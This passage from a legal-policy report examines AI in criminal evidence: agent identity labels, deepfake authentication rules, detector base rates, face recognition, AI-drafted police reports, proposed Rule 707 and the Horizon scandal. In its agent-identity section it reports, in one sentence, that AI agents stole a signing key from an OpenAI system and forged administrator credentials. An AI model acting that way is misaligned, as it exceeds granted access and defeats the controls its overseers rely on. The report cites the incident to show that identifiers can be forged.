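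Neither arrangement covers providers in countries that have not joined. The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, would give more countries a common procedure for sharing electronic evidence, but it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. In 2025 the Council of Europe asked its members whether a new treaty on AI and crime should cover mutual assistance, digital evidence and AI platforms' cooperation with prosecutors. Belgium said it should cover all three, though it doubted that a treaty was strictly necessary. The Council's working group has since chosen to write a non-binding recommendation on deepfakes, so the Council is unlikely to produce such a treaty soon.

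### Giving agents an identity

Hugging Face would have known on the first day whom to call if the agents had carried a reliable label naming OpenAI. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed such labels in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). A website dealing with an agent could look up its identifier and learn what system it was, who was responsible for it and whether it had caused trouble before.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues suggested a way to connect the agent to a person. They would extend the technology that lets people log into one website with an account from another. The user would give the agent a digitally signed token showing whom it acts for and what it may do. A gym's booking system could then refuse a request to cancel someone else's place, or at least record that the request came from Andrew's agent.

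These schemes would work best for people who intend to obey the law, such as Andrew. A fraudster would not label his agent, so the schemes would affect him only if banks and websites blocked unlabelled software. Doing so would also block many harmless programs, and the fraudster could evade the block because an agent that controls a browser can pass for a human visitor.

Labels also depend on keeping the signing keys secret. In July the agents stole a signing key from one of OpenAI's internal systems and used it to forge an administrator's credentials, which the system accepted. An agent with that ability could forge somebody else's label and give investigators the wrong name. Police should therefore treat an identifier as a lead and check it against the provider's logs.

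## Faked recordings and false claims of fakery

Anyone with cheap cloning software can now forge a recording. As a result, someone may offer a court a fake recording as genuine, or a guilty defendant may dismiss a genuine one as fake.

### How a recording reaches the jury

Before a jury in an American federal court can hear a recording, the party offering it must authenticate it, or show that it is what they say it is. If prosecutors have a recording of a man threatening a witness by phone, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires them to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the voice is his. The opinion of someone who knows his voice, such as his sister, is enough, even if that person has heard it only over the phone.

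The judge then considers whether a reasonable jury could find it more likely than not that the recording is genuine. The judge doesn't have to believe that it is, though on most other questions of admissibility the judge must personally be persuaded. If the evidence is sufficient, the jury hears the recording, the defence can attack it, and the jurors decide whether it is genuine and how much it proves. Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York who chairs the committee that proposes changes to these rules, describes the standard for authenticity as low (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

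That was reasonable while a convincing forgery took skill and time. But the mother in Leeds believed a faked voice was her daughter's and paid £4,000. If someone had recorded the call, she could have sworn in good faith, before she learned the truth, that the speaker was her daughter. In an American federal court, her opinion would normally have been enough to put the recording before a jury.

In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a civil dispute over a settlement, the defendant claimed that a recorded phone call was a deepfake. A federal judge in Virginia accepted the recording because a witness recognised the defendant's voice. The recording may well have been genuine. But in a memo that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for its May meeting, its adviser Daniel Capra, a Fordham law professor, objects that deepfakes can fool even people who know the voice.

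The danger is greater when a judge has to act quickly. Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice, take a threatening message to any courthouse and get a restraining order against him.

### Fakes that got into a case

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a housing dispute in California, the plaintiffs submitted videos that appeared to show a real witness speaking. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared them with a genuine video of the same woman. The speaker in the suspect videos talked in a monotone and did not pause where a person would, and her mouth movements did not match her words. One video's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the file, listed an iPhone 6 as the camera, but the plaintiffs' account required features that only an iPhone 15 or later has.

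Kolakowski dismissed the case as punishment for the fake videos. She suspected other exhibits too, but wrote that the court lacked the time, funding and expertise to test them. Capra thinks the videos were among the worst deepfakes ever, so the case is poor evidence that judges could detect a convincing one.

The closest criminal example the committee has collected comes from Texas, where an informant gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later dropped the case without explaining why on the public record. The facts came out in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that nobody has established that AI made the material. A stricter Rule 901 would not have prevented the indictment, because the rules of evidence do not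 apply to grand juries.

Sometimes prosecutors have to prove that a recording is fake. In 2026 a New Hampshire jury acquitted the influencer Jaxen Cole in the state's first deepfake prosecution. *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) treats the verdict as a sign of how hard it is to prove that AI made something. Jurors do not give reasons, so these jurors may have had other doubts. Proof is hardest under laws that cover only AI-made fakes, such as Italy's, because a jury may be sure that an image is false but not how it was made.

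### The draft rule on deepfakes

The committee has been working on a new Rule 901(c) since 2023. Under the draft, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item must first produce enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. If the party does so, whoever offered the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not genuine. According to the draft's explanatory note, testimony from a witness who recognises the voice will not ordinarily meet this higher standard.

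If the man accused of the phone threat argues only that voices are easy to clone, his sister's opinion is still enough to get the recording admitted. If he produces phone company records showing no such call, prosecutors will need stronger evidence, such as the original file on the witness's phone. Even if they persuade the judge, the defendant can still tell the jury that the recording is fake.

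If courts didn't first require some evidence of fakery, anybody could force an opponent to spend a lot of money by alleging a deepfake. New York's highest court came close to allowing this in *Matter of M.S.* (2026), a family case about videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. By four votes to three, the judges held that nobody had properly authenticated the videos. The majority noted that a person who had held them had technical skills. It gave no weight to the furniture matching the real room, reasoning that most fabricated videos use real places. The majority was right about the furniture, but the dissenters had the better argument about the burden. They feared that a party offering any video would now need an expert to disprove an unsupported deepfake claim.

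The draft works less well for a defendant's own evidence. Suppose he has a video of himself in another city at the time of the crime, and prosecutors produce enough evidence of fabrication. If the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the video is genuine, the judge would have to exclude it, even though a juror who thought there was a 40% chance that he was elsewhere could not convict him. Judges already apply the more-likely-than-not standard to much other defence evidence, but the committee could reasonably make an exception here.

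### Why the committee is waiting

In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the draft for comment, mainly because few courts had faced the problem. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, had surveyed federal judges in January, and 931 replied, 45% of those asked. Only 15 reported that a party had challenged an item as a deepfake, and only four of these had seen it happen in a criminal case. Five of the 15 favoured changing the rules, compared with 55% of the judges who had never seen such a challenge.

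The survey counted only challenges, so it missed any fakes that nobody questioned. Capra also warned that rulemaking is slow. Even if the committee had published the draft in May, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028, and the committee could have withdrawn it after the comments came in. The delay and the option to withdraw are strong reasons to publish the draft early.

The law professor Edward Cheng argues that courts need no new rule. He expects jurors to put less trust in recordings, and more in the witnesses who present them, as people learn how easy fakes are to make. Capra answers that deepfakes would fool jurors for a long time before that happened, and that a general loss of trust would affect genuine recordings as much as fake ones.

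The committee took up the question again in Boston on 15 October. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the meeting that she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in future. Devin Norder of Meta said people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports these warnings but also notes that few cases have been reported. Despite the warnings, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the work on AI evidence, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. That work also includes a separate proposal on the reliability of AI output.

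### Louisiana and Canada

A 2025 Louisiana law, Act 250, requires lawyers in civil cases to use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before offering it. A lawyer who offers evidence that they knew or should have known was false or artificially manipulated, without disclosing this, can be punished for contempt of court. The duty adds little work and applies before a fake reaches a judge. But it doesn't cover parties without lawyers, and a client's convincing fake can fool a careful lawyer. The law also doesn't change the test for admitting evidence.

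Canada has kept its existing law and advised judges how to apply it. Under the Canada Evidence Act, a party offering an electronic document needs only evidence capable of supporting a finding that it is authentic, much as in American federal courts. In October, Mach (2026) reported in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* that the council, which represents the country's senior judges, had issued non-binding guidance on AI and deepfakes.

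Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that the council wants judges to treat three questions separately: whether there is evidence that an item is what it is said to be, whether the court can rely on it for its purpose, and how much weight it deserves alongside the other evidence. A recording can therefore be admitted but carry little weight because nobody can explain where it came from. The council also advises judges to consider who is vouching for an item. A witness who "received this video from another person" can prove possession of the file but not the events it shows.

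The Canadian approach avoids the problem of the defendant's alibi video because the judge can admit it and give it limited weight. The approach suits a system in which judges try most criminal cases without a jury and explain their verdicts. American jurors don't explain theirs, so nobody can check whether they relied too heavily on a doubtful recording.

### Calling a true recording fake

Public awareness of deepfakes makes it easier for liars to dismiss real recordings as fake, an advantage that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend". Defendants have tried to use it in court. Lawyers for at least two people tried over the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Guy Reffitt and Joshua Doolin, suggested that recordings of their clients might be deepfakes. Both men were convicted.

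In *State v. Amyda* (2026), an Iowa sexual abuse case, the defendant said a video of the act was a deepfake but pointed to no evidence that it was. The appeal court upheld the decision to admit the video. In the Ontario case *R. v. Medow* (2025), the judge accepted that deepfake technology is improving but rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated police body-camera footage.

It would be unfair to demand evidence of tampering from a defendant who cannot examine the original. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a federal judge in California refused to let the defendant inspect the original wiretap equipment for signs of AI alteration, but left him free to argue the point to the jury. Capra objects that juries should not hear such allegations without supporting evidence. The objection is reasonable, but a court that expects evidence from the defence should be readier to give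 it the original files.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, some followed by the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. The claim raised support for the politician when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The researchers ran the experiments before realistic AI video was widely available, so a juror today might find the same claim about a video easier to believe. The participants were also judging politicians, who have to keep people's support, whereas a defendant needs only to create a reasonable doubt.

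General warnings about deepfakes can also do harm. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow reported in 2022 that telling people about deepfakes did not help them spot manipulated political videos and made them more likely to disbelieve real ones. This supports the approach of *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which an appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message. The defence had not connected the demonstration to any message in the case.

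### How often people and software are right

People are not much better than chance at spotting fakes. In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024), Alexander Diel and colleagues combined the results of 56 papers and found average accuracy of 62% for audio, 57% for video and 53% for images, where guessing would give 50%. In a 2023 experiment by Kimberly Mai and colleagues, 529 people listened to English or Mandarin speech and spotted 73% of the fakes. Hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly.

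Voice cloning has improved since then. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported in 2025 that listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. The listeners did not know the speakers, so a relative might do better in a quiet courtroom. But the relatives in these frauds were frightened and had seconds to decide.

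Detection software does well on the kinds of fakes it was trained on and much worse on others. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, freely available detectors scored about half as well as on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested three general chatbots on 20 videos made with OpenAI's Sora, after removing the watermarks. The chatbots failed to identify the videos as AI-generated between 78% and 95% of the time.

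Even an accurate detector can mislead a court if most disputed recordings are genuine. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 disputed recordings are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine recordings. It flags 45 fakes and 95 genuine recordings. Of the 140 flagged, only 32% are fake. The result depends heavily on how many fakes there were to begin with:

| Fakes among 1,000 recordings | Fakes flagged | Genuine recordings flagged | Share of flagged recordings that are fake |
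|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Nobody knows which row describes real courts, so an expert who testifies that a detector is "90% accurate" has not told the jury how likely the recording is to be fake.

If 50 in 1,000 recordings were fake, a flagged recording would have a 32% chance of being fake. The flag alone could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that somebody had made a deepfake. It probably should not satisfy the first step of draft Rule 901(c) either, because the recording would still be more likely genuine than fake. But if the flagged recording were the only evidence against a defendant, a juror who knew these figures could not be sure of guilt.

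A clean result is more useful to a prosecutor. Only five of the 860 recordings that the detector passes are fake, so a clean result lowers the chance that a recording is fake from 5% to about 0.6%. That holds only if the detector catches 90% of fakes, including those made with software newer than the detector.

### What a file's history can add

Other evidence can make a detector's result much more informative. Suppose a contradiction in the metadata, like the iPhone 6 in *Mendones*, appears in 40% of fakes and 2% of genuine recordings. Among the 140 flagged recordings, about 18 fakes and two genuine ones would have it, so roughly 90% of the recordings with both signs would be fake. This assumes the two signs are independent, which they may not be, because a messaging app that compresses a genuine video can strip its metadata and also confuse the detector.

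Capra has suggested eight kinds of fact that could support a deepfake challenge, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file, a gap in the record of who held it, and a party's known use of AI tools. Brinsa notes that at most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear in the recording. The others concern the file's history or facts outside it. The list will therefore stay useful longer than the signs Kolakowski noticed, which better software will remove.

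Metadata is easy to edit, so examiners prefer to have the device as well as the file. Lars Daniel, a digital forensics examiner, wrote in Forbes that a real photograph sits on a phone among thousands of others, with matching file names, system records and often location data. A threatening message that exists only as a screenshot, with no entry in the phone's message database, is probably fabricated. Defence lawyers can check for similar missing records when an informant gives the police a recording.

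Cameras could also record a file's history from the start. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies, has developed a standard called Content Credentials, under which a camera or program attaches a digitally signed record of a file's origin and edits. A court could check whether anybody had altered the record. Leica, Nikon, Sony and Canon have joined this or related efforts, but most photographs submitted as evidence still carry no such record. Its absence therefore does not show that a photograph is fake, and courts should not treat a victim's pictures as suspicious because an old phone could not sign them.

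A signature also cannot show that the scene was real. Someone can photograph a fake on a screen, and the camera will correctly record that it took a new photograph at that time. As Lee explains, the Canadian council makes the same distinction for logs and metadata, which can show that nobody changed a file after it was saved but not that its content was true when first recorded.

The best evidence about the Leeds call may be where the daughter was when it was made. If her phone was connected to a mast near her university and she was in a seminar with 12 other people, prosecutors can show that she did not make the call, whatever result a detector gives for the voice.

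## When a machine's output is the prosecution's evidence

The record of which mast the daughter's phone used also comes from a machine, but it only logs an event, and an engineer can explain how. Other systems produce a conclusion, such as that the man in a shop's camera footage is the man in a police photograph. That output may be authentic, meaning that it came from the named program, and still be wrong. A lawyer can ask an eyewitness how far away she stood and whether she had been drinking, but can't cross-examine a program. The officer who ran it may know how to use it but not how it works.

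### Face matches

Face-recognition software converts a picture of a face into a set of numbers and compares it with the sets for stored photographs, sometimes millions of them. It normally returns a ranked list of the most similar faces, each with a score, and an examiner chooses which candidate to pass to detectives. If the offender isn't in the database, the list may contain only lookalikes.

Searching a large database makes false matches likely even with accurate software. Suppose a program wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, and police search 10 million photographs. On average, ten innocent people will match. If the offender is also in the database and the program finds him, he is one of about 11 people who match, so without other evidence each has only about a 9% chance of being the offender.

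Errors can also start with the image police use for a search. Clare Garvie of Georgetown University reported in *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019) that New York detectives had a poor image of a man stealing beer and thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson. They searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead, and arrested someone from the results. Also in 2019, the US standards agency NIST found that many face recognition programs produced false matches between 10 and 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones, though the gap was much smaller in some of the most accurate programs.

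In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams over watches stolen from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. Facial recognition software had matched a frame from the shop's camera to his old driving licence photograph. Police had then shown a set of photographs to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked Williams. Prosecutors dropped the case. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone on a face match alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests after face matches in the United States.

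No jury saw the match in Williams's case, because the police had used it as a lead and then relied on the contractor. Stricter rules on trial evidence would not have prevented his arrest. The rules in the Detroit settlement would have helped more, because a line-up built around a lookalike tends to confirm the software's mistake.

### Enhanced video

Enhancement software sharpens blurred or low-resolution footage. Older techniques mostly brighten or enlarge what the camera recorded. An AI enhancer adds detail based on what it has learned from many other images about how sharp pictures usually look. The result can include a hand, a face or an object in a hand that the camera never captured.

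In *State v. Puloka* (2024), Joshua Puloka was charged with murder in Washington state over a shooting outside a bar that killed three people. He said he had acted in self-defence. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video that an editor had enhanced with software from Topaz Labs. The prosecution's video analyst said the enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original and that the software had added and removed information.

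Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video. Washington courts admit a new scientific technique only if specialists generally accept it, and he found that forensic video analysts did not accept this one. He also feared a "trial within a trial" about a process that nobody could review. That reasoning applies equally to a prosecutor's enhanced video. The ruling did not affect the original footage, which will usually be available in such cases, so excluding the enhancement deprives the jury of little reliable information.

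### Transcripts and translations

Speech-recognition software turns a recorded call or interview into text. It makes more mistakes with background noise, overlapping voices and accents that were rare in its training data. It may also invent sentences. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper program on thousands of short recordings and found entirely invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts. In one example, a speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, but in the transcript he killed a number of people. Newer programs may do better, but at that rate, transcripts of hundreds of hours of police recordings would contain many invented passages.

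Courts usually treat the recording as the evidence and the transcript as an aid. This safeguard is weaker than it looks, because people who are given a suggested wording for an unclear recording tend to hear those words in it, as the linguist Helen Fraser has shown.

Machine translation raises the same difficulty. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a Kansas trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver whether he could search the car. The Spanish it produced meant something closer to "Can I find the car?" The driver let him search, and the trooper found drugs. A federal judge excluded the drugs because the government had not shown that the driver understood what he was agreeing to. The judge could compare the question with the translation because a camera had recorded the conversation.

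### Police reports drafted by AI

Axon, an American company that makes police body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that writes a police report from a camera's audio. The officer edits the text and signs it. Such a program can mishear, omit anything nobody said aloud, or treat irrelevant sound as part of the incident. When police in Heber City, Utah, were testing report-writing software, one draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because a Disney film was playing in the background.

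A jury would spot that error. A plausible one, such as a claim that a suspect "reached for his waistband", is more dangerous because a tired officer may sign it and later remember it as true. In American federal trials, prosecutors generally can't put a police report before the jury as proof of what happened. But they use it to decide on charges, and officers read it to refresh their memories before testifying.

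The closest thing to a judicial finding came in a civil case about immigration agents' use of force in Chicago. Judge Sara Ellis noted in November 2025 that body-camera footage showed an agent asking ChatGPT to write the narrative for a report from a short description and some images. She wrote that this undermined the credibility of such reports and might explain why some of them did not match the footage.

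A defence lawyer needs the AI's first draft to question an officer properly, because it shows what the officer added, changed or left alone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Axon's Draft One did not keep it. An Axon manager had said that storing drafts would create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. That is a poor reason to discard evidence. Since January 2026, California has required police to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report, and to state on the report that AI helped to write it.

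### The reliability test and the gap in it

American federal courts test expert evidence under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party offering an expert must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion applies those methods reliably to the case.

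In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested what judges might consider, including whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it.

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on an AI system, but it may not apply when an officer with no expertise presents the output. Capra explains this gap in a memo in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Agenda Book* (2026). His main example is a face match presented by someone who operated the machine but did not know how it worked.

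Other rules do not fill the gap. Rule 901, the authenticity rule, sets a lower standard. Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude evidence whose unfair effect substantially outweighs its value, but the judge must assess that value as if the evidence were true. In *United States v. Evans* (2013), a federal appeals court held that a trial judge's disbelief of a birth certificate was not a valid reason to exclude it under Rule 403. On that approach, a judge would have to assume that a doubtful face match was correct, and so treat it as powerful evidence.

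### Proposed Rule 707

In response, the committee voted eight to one in May 2025 to publish a draft of a new Rule 707, according to the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*. The draft, published in August 2025, would have applied the Rule 702 standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would have been expert testimony. It exempted simple scientific instruments.

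The comment period closed on 16 February 2026. Of 59 written comments, three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The most common complaint concerned the phrase "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favours limits on litigation, objected that the phrase would literally cover a computer printout. Capra thought such criticism exaggerated, because the draft covered only output equivalent to an expert's opinion, but he recommended changing the phrase anyway.

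The revised draft, which Furman set out in the committee's May 2026 report, applies to evidence that is "a product of artificial intelligence". It repeats the four Rule 702 requirements and adds others. Normally, the party offering the output must provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" a judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side must get reasonable notice. The draft exempts facts that a court can accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps.

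Under the draft's explanatory note, a court should usually find a process not shown to be reliable if nobody can explain how it reached its result. An expert can overcome this by explaining how the system learned and showing, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors. Most modern AI, including face recognition, would probably need such an expert, since even the makers cannot trace one match through millions of learned numbers. In practice, most disputes would be about the validation studies.

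### For and against the rule

The Justice Department opposes Rule 707. Its representative on the committee, Elizabeth Shapiro, argued in May that the problem had not yet appeared in court and that judges could already demand an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how lawyers present evidence. She also worried that the rule would cover common tools that combine AI with ordinary software.

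The argument from Rule 611 is weak, because Capra once collected 25 kinds of action that judges had taken under the rule, and none involved excluding evidence as unreliable. The argument that the problem is rare is better. A witness whose paper appears in a hearing packet from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) searched for cases in which someone offered a generative AI system's conclusions as evidence without an expert, and had found none by January 2026.

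Federal public defenders gave the opposite account. Nicole Owens, a defender in Idaho, told the committee that police witnesses already present the results of analytical tools that they did not design or test and cannot explain. She distinguished a plain copy of a phone's contents, which may not need an expert, from an AI tool's conclusions about which of the phone's contacts matter most. Both accounts can be true, because a search of published cases would miss much of what the defenders see. Most American criminal cases end in guilty pleas, and judges rarely write opinions about evidence that nobody challenged.

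The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). But the New York City Bar Association and the American Civil Liberties Union said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Capra counted 24 commenters who thought a rule was needed now and 12 who thought it premature.

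Some critics feared that the rule would let parties introduce AI evidence without a human expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied in a comment letter that "the status quo already allows this". She is right about the present law, and the revised draft would make it harder to introduce such evidence without an expert. It would also ordinarily require defendants like Puloka to find an expert, though the public defenders evidently think the rule is worth that burden.

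On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised draft. It reported this to its parent committee for the June meeting and planned to reconsider the draft in October with technical experts and trial lawyers. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the October session as meant to decide whether Rule 707 and the deepfake rule are necessary. By early December the committee had announced no decision on Rule 707. Law360 attributes the delay partly to worries about burdens on lawyers and disagreement over how to define AI.

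According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (May 2026), no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years. If the committee published a draft in August 2027, the rule would probably take effect in December 2029 at the earliest. Until then, defence lawyers will have to argue that Rule 702 already covers a machine's opinion when an officer presents it, and judges may disagree.

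### The English presumption and the Post Office

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on a computer record had to prove that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought the requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. The ordinary presumption that mechanical instruments work correctly then applied to computers too.

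The Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, at about the same time. It showed shortfalls at many branches, and between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office prosecuted more than 700 of the people who ran them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed the computer for an alleged shortfall of about £74,000, but she went to prison over it in 2010 while pregnant.

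A defendant could rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of known errors, and a branch manager saw only her own screen. Experts argued about Horizon at Misra's trial, so the presumption alone did not convict her, but it helped the Post Office to treat the system as sound while failing to disclose material that would have cast doubt on it. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs could have caused such shortfalls. The Court of Appeal then quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

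Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. It suggested that any change focus on evidence generated by software and exclude everyday material such as text messages, photographs and breath-test readings. Ministers had not replaced the presumption by the end of 2025, though they may have acted since. In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists led by Paul Marshall proposed a simpler remedy, which would require a party relying on computer evidence to first disclose the computer's known faults and the history of changes to it.

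Disclosing Horizon's faults would have helped Misra more than bringing back section 69, because someone at Fujitsu would probably have signed a certificate that Horizon was working. Neither disclosure of faults nor a certificate is enough for AI. A face-recognition program can be working properly and still name the wrong person, because some false matches are normal. The court needs to know how often the program is wrong on pictures like the one in the case.

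### Confronting a machine

The US Constitution gives a defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not rely on a laboratory certificate alone to prove that a substance was cocaine, because the analyst who signed it was a witness. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), it held that the right can also apply when an expert repeats an absent analyst's statements to support an opinion, because the jury is being asked to accept those statements as true.

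Lower courts have mostly held that a machine is not a witness. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed a Google Earth image with an automatic marker at the place of an arrest, because the marker was not a person's statement. This rule works well enough for a marker on a map but badly for a face match, because a defendant can question the analyst who writes "this is cocaine" but not the program that picks him out as a suspect. He can still insist on questioning any examiner who chose his face from a list, because that choice was a human judgement.

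Roth argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that lawyers need other ways to test a machine, such as access to the program before trial and disclosure of its earlier results. Software companies often object that their source code is a trade secret. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the defence could examine the code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples, under a confidentiality order. New York's highest court, however, held in *People v. Wakefield* (2022) that withholding the same program's code did not violate the right to confrontation, because the code was not a witness and its creator had testified.

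New Jersey's approach is better because secrecy can hide real faults, and a protective order addresses the risk of copying. In 2016, Valerie Caproni, a federal judge in New York who now sits on the evidence committee, ordered the city's laboratory to disclose the code of its own DNA program. A defence expert found an undisclosed function that discarded some data.

For an AI system, though, the source code explains little, because a match depends mostly on numbers the system learned during training. The defence will usually gain more from running the system on pictures it chooses, which does not require the company to reveal its code. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), another New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to hand over details of the face-recognition software that New York police had used to identify a robbery suspect, including its error rates and the other candidates it had returned.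 The list of other candidates may matter most, because the robber may be on it.

### What a court should ask for

Judges can ask for most of this without a new rule. The checklist in the draft Rule 707 note is a good start, particularly its questions about testing in similar conditions and about whether independent evaluators can use the system. The answers will differ from one tool to another:

| Output | Test that resembles the case | Error to measure | What police should keep |
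|---|---|---|---|
| Face match | Images of similar quality and angle, searched in a database of similar size | How often it returns a stranger, by race, sex and age | The original image, any edits, the full candidate list and scores |
| Enhanced video | Sharp footage that testers have degraded and then enhanced | Objects or movements added or removed | The original file and every processing step |
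| Transcript | Recordings with similar noise and accents | Wrong or invented words that change the meaning | The audio |
| Drafted report | Incidents with full video for comparison | False statements and important omissions | The first draft and the officer's edits |

An overall accuracy figure can hide a high error rate on the kind of evidence in the case. Suppose a face-recognition program is 99% accurate on passport photographs. A court can infer very little from that about its accuracy on a face seen from above at a petrol station at night.

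The number of tests also matters. If a program makes no errors in 30 tests, its true error rate could still be about 10%, because a program that is wrong one time in ten has roughly a 4% chance of passing all 30. As a rule of thumb, *n* tests without an error support a claim that the rate is below about 3/*n*. A company that claims fewer than one error in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 error-free tests on material like the evidence in the case.

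The tests must also cover the version and settings police used. Companies update hosted AI systems often, and a study of last year's model may be of little use in judging this year's. Lowering the score at which a program reports a match produces more matches, including more wrong ones. A language model may give a different answer each time, so a court considering an AI summary of 10,000 messages could have someone run the same version 20 times. If four of the runs leave out the message in which the defendant refused to take part, a lawyer needs to read the messages.
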